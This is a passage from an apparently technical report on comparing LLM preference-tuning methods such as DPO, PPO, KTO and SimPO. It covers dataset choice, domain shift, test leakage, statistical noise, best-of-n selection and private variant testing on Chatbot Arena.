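| None (SFT only) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2, a larger version of SHP | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Anthropic HH | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (2024) | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
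| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspect scores | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart. Much of that gap comes from the Arena votes, because training on them made the model far less safe. Without the safety category, the 14 averages span 5.5 points.

More data did not reliably help. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs worked as well as training on Anthropic HH, which had 17 times as many, and half a million pairs from SHP-2 added almost nothing to the average score. Labelling mattered more. Training on UltraFeedback gave results 0.7 points better when the researchers averaged GPT-4's scores for separate aspects than when they used its overall score. They also trained on three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The average score was 57.3 with answers from the strongest models,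 58.1 with answers from middling models and 57.5 with answers from the weakest, so answers from stronger models gave no clear advantage.

Ivison and colleagues also trained with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same pairs as for DPO, after cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean gain was 0.7 points, and a paired t-test on the five differences gives p ≈ 0.04. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points in safety, entirely because training on a set of Arena votes from 2023 lowered the safety score less with PPO than with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower in safety on average.

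With DPO, the average difference between two of the five datasets, taken over every possible pair, is 2.9 points, about four times the 0.7-point gain from switching to PPO. This average is a fairer comparison than the full range across the datasets, which would exaggerate the importance of data because a range grows with the number of options. Changing the method also takes longer than changing the data. A PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while a DPO run took nine hours.

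Ivison and colleagues rank data quality first, followed by the algorithm, the quality of PPO's reward model and the choice of prompts for PPO. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly through better mathematics results. The datasets differ in topic, size, writers and labels all at once, so "quality" is partly a judgment made after seeing the results. Preference leakage may also have raised UltraFeedback's scores somewhat, because GPT-4 models judged two of the three instruction-following tests.

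### What later studies confirm and revise

Djuhera and colleagues provide a partial update with newer models. They trained eight models with DPO on five datasets, kept the training settings fixed and ran 14 tests. TuluDPO, a general-purpose dataset, gave the highest average on all eight models. The averages ranged from 50.2 to 54.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 57.0 to 59.6 on Qwen-2.5-7B, so the choice of data still changes the average by a few points. TuluDPO is more than four times the size of UltraFeedback, so its lead may not be due to quality alone.

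The same researchers combined parts of all five datasets into a new one, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Training on UltraMix instead of TuluDPO raised scores by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. Their first version kept only pairs with well-written prompts and labels that agreed with the reward model, and it beat TuluDPO by just 0.2 points on Llama. Most of the gain came after they added mathematics, coding and general questions to improve weak test results. They reported the final version's scores on those same tests, so some of its lead may come from choosing data to suit them.

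*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) challenges the finding that the strength of the writers hardly matters. Its theory and experiments indicate that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. The results from the three UltraFeedback subsets do not rule this out, because they differ by less than a point and come from single training runs, which makes them weak evidence either way.

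Better labels can clearly help. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger labelling model, DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.9 points and SimPO's rose by 9.0. SimPO's gain was about twice its original lead over DPO.

### Two methods that change places

In the PPO experiments, two methods swap ranks when only the dataset changes, from the AI-labeled Nectar to UltraFeedback. The starting model, the tests and the number of pairs stay the same.

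| Measure | Nectar, DPO | Nectar, PPO | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 68.1 | 60.1 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Instruction following | 48.4 | 47.4 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Average of all six categories | 58.4 | 58.7 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

With Nectar, DPO leads by 8.0 points in truthfulness. With UltraFeedback, PPO leads by 2.2. The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% intervals are about ±4.6 points for the first lead and ±4.4 for the second. DPO's lead is therefore too large to blame on the choice of questions, but PPO's is not. The shift between the two datasets is

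$$(71.5 - 69.3) - (60.1 - 68.1) = 10.2 \text{ points}$$

with an interval of about ±6.4. Changing the dataset therefore removed DPO's advantage, although it remains unclear whether PPO is truly better on UltraFeedback. A company that sold DPO training could have announced the first result, and a company that sold PPO training the second, without either misreporting a number.

The order of KTO and DPO also reverses in the SimPO paper. Mistral-7B models trained on UltraFeedback's original answers scored 10.4% on Arena-Hard with DPO and 5.6% with KTO. When Meng and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned Mistral and had it write its own training answers, DPO scored 16.3% and KTO 17.9%. This reversal is harder to interpret, because the starting model and the labelling model changed along with the answers, and KTO's lead in the second setup is well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval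 2, DPO led by about two points in both setups.

### How much of a gain survives on new kinds of data

Customers rarely have the same data as a method's developers. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences from one domain (the source) and tested them on another (the target). They compared SFT alone with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

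They ran three such tests:

- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles
- from engineering questions to cooking questions, both from SHP
- from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence

For the summaries, GPT-5-nano compared each model's output with a human-written one. The table gives Llama's win rates after training on Reddit data only.

| Training | Reddit summaries | News summaries | Gap |
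|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO added 30.3 points to SFT on Reddit and 22.0 on news, so it kept 73% of its gain on news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the large gap between DPO's Reddit and news scores that it specialises too much in its training domain. But the gap was already 29 points before any training, and DPO did about as well on news as GRPO and PPO. GRPO's gap is small mainly because its Reddit score is low. DPO leads GRPO by 27 points on Reddit but has no lead on news, so a company that tested only on Reddit would have greatly overstated DPO's advantage for a news publisher.

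On cooking questions, the models seemed to lose almost nothing, partly because the judge accepted answers that treated roasting a turkey as an engineering problem. When the researchers told it to penalise answers in the wrong style for the domain, the win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering questions fell by 3.8 points. KTO did better than DPO in one setting of the safety test. Without SFT, KTO brought OLMo to a safety score of 76.5% on violent requests, compared with 58.1% for DPO.

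These results cover two fairly small models and one direction of transfer per test, so the 73% is not a general conversion rate.

### Tests that resemble the training data

The same study shows how much a model's score can rise when its training data resembles the test data. In two DPO runs, a larger model wrote the preferred summaries used to train a Llama model. The trained model won 62.9% of the news comparisons when those summaries were of Reddit posts, and 78.5% when they were of news articles. Both runs used the same larger model and the same method, so the 15.6-point difference came from training on the kind of text in the test.

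Ivison and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics. When they ran PPO with a large reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on the test set rose from 46% to 62%. Training this way is legitimate, but the gain shows improvement on GSM8K-style problems, not necessarily in mathematics generally.

KTO's human evaluation is limited because its training data and test prompts both came from OpenAssistant. An outsider can check whether training and test prompts share a source, then repeat the test with prompts from elsewhere. If the method's lead shrinks, it depended at least partly on the similarity between the training and test prompts.

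In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from a different dataset, Anthropic HH. With the best settings for each method, a reward model scored SimPO's answers higher than DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lower on 47.5%. SimPO's lead is modest, but the change of data may not be the reason, because the model and the judge also differ from those in the SimPO paper.

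### Leaked test questions

A leak is more serious than a resemblance, because the training data then contains the test's own prompts or answers. If a share $c$ of the questions leaked, the score is

$$S = (1-c)\,S_{\text{new}} + c\,S_{\text{leaked}}$$

where $S_{\text{new}}$ and $S_{\text{leaked}}$ are the model's accuracy on unseen and leaked questions. A model that gets 50% of the unseen questions and 90% of the leaked ones right would score 54% if a tenth of the test had leaked. Training two methods on the same leaked data does not guarantee a fair comparison, because one may memorise more than the other.

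When the training data is public, an outsider can search it for test prompts, first for exact matches and then for long shared strings of words. Finding paraphrases requires a search by meaning. Scoring the leaked questions separately from the rest gives a first estimate of how much the leak raised the score, and retraining without the leaked questions gives a better one. When the data is private, the outsider can write new questions of the same type and difficulty. A leak is likely if the model does much worse on these than on the original test, while models that predate the test do not. A model that completes a test question word for word from its opening was probably trained on it, though failing to do so doesn't rule that out.

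The original version of UltraFeedback has a known leak of prompts from TruthfulQA, so Ivison and colleagues used a cleaned version for their main comparison. When they trained a model on only the 811 pairs with those prompts, its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7, so the leaked prompts did not raise the score in that small run. TruthfulQA scores can also rise sharply for reasons unrelated to leaks. Djuhera and colleagues found that training on a dataset of only programming tasks raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points and Qwen's by 0.5. A sudden gain on one test is a reason to search for a leak but does not prove one. The UltraFeedback leak does not affect KTO's published benchmark table, which leaves out TruthfulQA.

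### What a helpfulness win rate leaves out

A judge who picks the more helpful of two answers gives a single overall verdict, so clear formatting or a confident tone can win even if the answer contains a false statement. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested this by altering one model's Arena-Hard answers. Changing an important fact in every answer cut the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%.

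The same researchers measured the same models' knowledge, instruction following and safety before and after preference training. Their SOS-Bench combines 19 existing tests with known correct answers, totaling about 152,000 questions. They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on different SFT data, and trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows how many points each score changed.

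| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

World knowledge fell in all three models by more than the margin of error of about 0.7 points. The changes in instruction following could all be due to chance, since the margin of error there is about 5 points. Only the Magpie model clearly improved in safety. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard column would conclude that DPO had greatly improved all three models. The experiment covers one model size and one preference dataset. Ivison and colleagues tested a larger set of datasets and found that factual knowledge stayed within about a point of its starting value.

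Safety can also fall sharply while helpfulness rises. Training on the 2024 Arena votes raised Tülu 2's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 and lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The voters may also have disliked refusals, which raise the safety score when a request is dangerous.

The length of training can also affect benchmark scores differently. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three passes through the data, AlpacaEval 2 scores improved throughout, but GSM8K scores peaked after one pass and scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, peaked after half a pass. A developer who stopped training at the best AlpacaEval 2 score would have chosen a model that scored below its earlier peak on the other two.

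Ethayarajh and colleagues report a similar trade-off for KTO. They list recommended settings for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with and without an SFT stage before KTO. Without SFT, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was higher (16.6% compared with 13.0%), but accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was lower (20.4% compared with 32.4%).

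## How chance and selective reporting inflate a result

Even with a fair judge and suitable data, chance will usually give one of two equally good training methods a higher score. A company that tries many models or tests can report only the results where chance raised its score.

### Three sources of chance

The choice of prompts is the best understood of the three. The usual standard error accounts for both this choice and the randomness in a model's answers, and adding prompts reduces the error from both.

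The training run also involves chance. A number called the random seed determines a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. Training twice with different seeds gives two slightly different models, and testing them on more prompts does not remove the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models that differed only in their training seed and found that the seed mattered on some tests and hardly at all on others. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, more pairs of models differed significantly than the choice of questions could explain. Fewer did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description.

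If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of a method's score from one run to the next, and a team trains each of two methods $K$ times, the error of the difference is roughly

$$SE_{\text{total}}^2 = SE_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K}$$

Suppose the sampling of prompts gives the difference between two methods' scores a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% interval is ±3.5 points. If each method's score also varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval grows to ±4.5 points with one run per method. Averaging five runs per method narrows it to ±3.7 points. With only one run per method, it would still be ±2.8 points even with unlimited prompts.

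The third source is the model judge, which may give a different verdict when it sees the same two answers again. If these changes are independent from prompt to prompt, they add to the scatter of the verdicts, so the usual standard error already includes them. It doesn't include anything that shifts all the verdicts together, such as rewording the judge's instructions, so error bars based on it alone are too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to AlpacaEval 2, a margin reported as ±3.5 points should be between ±5.8 and ±8.8.

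### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A paired comparison, the prompt-by-prompt method that Miller recommends, averages the differences between two models' scores. The variance of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$\sigma_D^2 = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the covariance is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts.

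This variance determines how many prompts a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for detecting a true difference $\delta$:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power at 80%, so it would detect a real difference of this size in 80% of repetitions. For two independent win rates near 50%, each variance is 0.25, so $\sigma_D^2$ is 0.5. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 7.85 × 0.5/0.0004, or about 9,800 prompts for each model.

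With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two models' results, $\sigma_D^2$ falls to $0.5(1-\rho)$. If each model either wins or loses each prompt, this nearly equals the share of prompts that only one model wins.

| Correlation | Prompts that only one model wins | Prompts needed to detect 2 points | Smallest difference detectable with 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9,800 | 7.0 points |
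| 0.5 | 25% | 4,900 | 4.9 points |
| 0.8 | 10% | 2,000 | 3.1 points |

AlpacaEval 2 therefore cannot reliably detect a 2-point difference even under the most favourable of these assumptions.

Kotawala measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pairing cut the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15, which would reduce 9,800 prompts to about 4,600. Those tests had right and wrong answers, so the reduction may differ for win rates. It is probably larger when comparing two versions of one model.

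Power calculators can understate how many prompts a test needs. Three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala checked give half the correct number if the user takes the natural shortcut of multiplying their output by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 prompts when the test needs 1,028.

Related prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, the models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. Treating the questions as independent, Kotawala calculated that 432 would be enough to detect the gap. But most of the gap came from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the test contains.

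Researchers who cannot add prompts can have each model answer every prompt several times and average the scores. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison and by about 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so it is unclear how much averaging would help with answers scored by a judge.

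### Testing many differences at once

A threshold of p < 0.05 allows a false alarm in one test out of 20 when there is no real difference. With $m$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

If two methods perform equally well, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold is 23% for five independent tests and 64% for 20. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps this chance at 5% or less even if the tests aren't independent. Suppose a company compares two methods on five benchmarks and gets p = 0.03 on one of them and p > 0.2 on the rest. The corrected threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so none of the results is significant.

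Correcting for multiple tests lowers statistical power. With five tests, the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 2.58, and detecting a 2-point difference between independent win rates takes about 14,600 prompts instead of 9,800. Rankings involve many more comparisons than readers may notice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on the knowledge test MMLU. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after correcting for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

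A correction for multiple tests can also hide a real effect. OpenAI once tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five parts of the work of making a biological weapon. Chan explains in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI treated the parts as five separate tests, and after correction none of the improvements was significant. Chan argues that they were parts of one task and that their combined effect was significant. The stricter statistics produced the more reassuring result for the company. Naming one main outcome before the experiment prevents both this problem and the false positives that come from running many tests.

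No correction works if readers don't know how many tests a company ran, or how many ways it ran them. Chan's example is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o, which reported an MMLU score of 88.7%. OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to reason step by step but compared its score with other models' scores without such prompting. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed the method in a caption, so a careful reader could spot the mismatch.

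### Reporting the best of several models

Suppose a company trains several equally good models, tests them all and reports only the highest score. If each score has an independent random error, the reported score is probably too high, because it is the one with the most favorable error.

With two models, the higher score equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is correct in expectation, and the expected distance between two normal errors is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the higher score is too high by $s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or $0.56s$. For $n$ models, the chance that every standardised error is below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and its mean is

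$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The expected excess is $m_n s$, which is about $1.5s$ for ten models and $2.0s$ for 27. On a test of 805 prompts, $s$ is 1.76 points for a win rate near 50%. The best of ten models that all deserve 50% would score 52.7% on average, and the best of 27 would score 53.5%.

The excess is smaller if all the models answer the same prompts, because an easy set of prompts raises every score equally and doesn't affect which model comes first. Only the part of the error that differs between models affects the ranking. If the models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the excess becomes $m_n s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the best of ten models scores about $1.1s$ too high instead of $1.5s$.

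The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much SimPO could have gained by trying up to 48 settings, compared with 12 for DPO. If all the settings were equally good, SimPO's expected advantage would be $(2.23 - 1.63)s$. With a standard error of 1.4 points, that is about 0.8 points, or 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5. SimPO's smallest raw lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.6 points, so this kind of luck would explain less than a third of it.

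A company can remove this inflation by picking its model on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another. The error in the new score is independent of the choice and is zero on average, so the lucky winner from the example would score about 50%. The second set of prompts must not have been used in the selection, and a company that keeps retesting until it likes the result is selecting again.

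### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this kind of selection affects Arena. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose language models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. Its data cover about two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers.

Arena removes the votes on unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to find these models themselves. From January to March 2025 they collected 5,864 comparisons from the website, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Another 16 from Meta appeared on a separate leaderboard for images. The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. Meta's count may also be atypical, since the company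 was about to launch Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues then simulated the benefit of such testing and found that the best of 20 variants could be expected to score about 50 points above the average variant. (A summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants, which contradicts the detailed account.) LMArena, the company that ran the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The choice was arbitrary, and the gain is proportional to the spread. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expected it to disappear as new votes arrived.

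The two sides are largely measuring different things. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The table shows the expected gain from publishing the best variant, both if all variants are identical and if their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues use the 20-point value as an illustration.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain, all from chance | Different variants: total gain | Part of that total due to chance |
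|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

These figures use the exact mean $m_n$. Singh and colleagues use an upper bound on it, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which gives 18 points for 50 identical variants.

When the variants differ, most of the gain reflects a real preference among Arena's voters for the chosen model, and LMArena is right that new votes will not erase that part of the gain. The Decoder reported that LMArena also considers it a good thing if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people. But a company that is allowed to test 27 variants can overtake one that submits a single model, even if the first company's models are worse on average. The variant that wins the most votes may also be no better at anything else.

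The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval was about ±21 points, and two identical models with that much error would typically differ by 12 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Chance alone can therefore move a model several places. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.03).

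The paper also claims that Arena had an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024, that every provider could submit private models, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised in that reply to state explicitly that all providers could test several variants, so the published rules had evidently not made this clear.

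### Unequal access to Arena's data

Arena's visitors also supply prompts, which companies can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena disputed the last figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about whether "open" includes models with restrictive licences, since the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

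Part of the inequality came from how often Arena showed each model. On one day, a single Google model appeared in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while the highest rate for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. The removal of older models also contributed to the inequality. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena did not contest this count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

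To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of Arena data and other examples. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

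The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied, fairly, that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with a model judge, so the figure does not apply to the live leaderboard. But Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, and 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Training on Arena data would therefore probably help on the live site too, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

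### The Llama 4 model that Meta did not release

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena rating that belonged to a different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Meta had called the customised model an experimental chat version, and a spokesperson said the company experiments with many custom variants. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed provider that tested 27 private variants and then took second place.

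LMArena responded that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what it expected of companies and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement quoted in Willison, 2025, on 8 April). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version of Maverick to Arena and announced stricter rules.

New votes can correct a lucky score only if people are voting on the model the company released. More votes for the experimental Maverick would have given a more precise score for that model but no information about the one users could download.

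### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) still allows companies to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant unless the company withdraws it, and shares the result privately. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version online in October 2026, keeps these rules.

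Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's policy does neither, although it limits the number of variants to what its systems can handle.

Arena's main safeguard, in place since September 2025, is to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. If the votes from before the release still count, new votes reduce the inflation but don't remove it. For example, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models with 2,000 votes each would start about 16 points too high and still be about 8 points too high after 2,000 more votes. Calculating the score from new votes alone would avoid this. Arena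 did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward.

Arena also has a rule to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case, but it covers only companies that offer a model on Arena before its general release and want a public score immediately. They must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

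Outsiders may now have less data to check the rankings with. In the *Chatbot Arena Policy* that applied in mid-2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. It promises only a fraction of the data in its 2026 policy.

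## What happens when outsiders retrain the methods under equal conditions

To find out whether a company trained a rival method badly, outsiders must retrain the methods, searching equally thoroughly for good settings for each. Testing the company's models on new prompts removes the luck from its score but cannot reveal bad training, because a badly trained model does badly on any prompts.

### How unequal tuning creates a lead

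Suppose the inventors of method A try dozens of settings for their own method but run method B once, with the default settings of a public code library. If $S_A(h)$ is A's score with settings $h$, and $h_0$ stands for B's defaults, the lead they report has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\max_h S_A(h) - S_B(h_0)}_{\text{reported lead}} = \underbrace{\max_h S_A(h) - \max_h S_B(h)}_{\text{lead after equal tuning}} + \underbrace{\max_h S_B(h) - S_B(h_0)}_{\text{what B loses at its defaults}}$$

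The last term cannot be negative if the search includes the defaults, so this kind of unequal tuning always favours A.

Tuning a neglected setting can raise a method's score by as much as the leads that papers report for new methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), whose original versions have no $\beta$. They added one and tuned it, keeping the best learning rate they had found without it. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, ORPO gained 3.5 points and ASFT 8.3. On summarising Reddit posts, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. By comparison, SimPO's largest reported lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.4 points.

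The history of DPO and PPO shows how this can mislead a whole field. By early 2024, DPO models led many academic tests, although the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether researchers had simply been training PPO badly. One of their tests was APPS, a set of programming problems on which test cases decide whether the code works, so no judge is involved. They started from ordinary PPO with batches of 64 examples and made three changes, one after another:

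- They normalised the advantages, which are PPO's estimates of how much better or worse than expected each answer was.
- They used larger batches.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the trained model instead of keeping it frozen.

The table gives the percentage of problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved with five attempts at each. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, which become preference pairs for further training.

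| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On the introductory problems, ordinary PPO scored 16 points below iterative DPO, while PPO with all three changes scored 10 points above it. A comparison of DPO and PPO could therefore favor either method, depending on which version of PPO was used. The changes mattered much less in dialogue, where they raised PPO's reward-model score only from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611 there, below even ordinary PPO.

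Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO beats DPO in all their experiments, but they may have tuned DPO less carefully in some of them. On CodeContest, a set of difficult programming problems, their DPO model solved nothing and wrote meaningless code, which looks more like a failed training run than the best DPO can do. On a safety dataset, DPO at first gave safe answers to only 55.4% of prompts. That rose to 71.8% after extra SFT on safe answers, to 95.8% after the researchers also removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, and to 99.9% with iterative DPO. PPO reached 99.5%, and its answers were still more helpful than DPO's. Ivison and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same preference pairs and found that PPO scored only 0.7 points higher on average.

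Tuning may not explain all of PPO's advantage. Xu and colleagues give an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% under the reference model. The only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has zero DPO loss, although nobody judged the third answer. PPO rules this model out because its penalty for departing from the reference model would be infinite.

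### The same search for eight methods

Gorbatovski and colleagues searched the same number of settings for each of their eight methods, which they divide into pairwise and pointwise. The pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) use losses that depend on the difference between the scores of the two answers. The pointwise methods (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) use losses that push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, although Cal-DPO's formula also contains a pairwise term.

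The researchers first gave every method a separate SFT stage. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, and win rates for a smaller Llama model on 500 Reddit summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Type | Arena-Hard | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6% | 35.6% |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% | 91.4% |
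| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% | 87.2% |

According to the paper, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse after tuning. SimPO and ORPO score higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, but each score has an interval of about ±2 points. If we treat the scores as independent, SimPO's 2.5-point lead has a p-value of about 0.06, so it could be real, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

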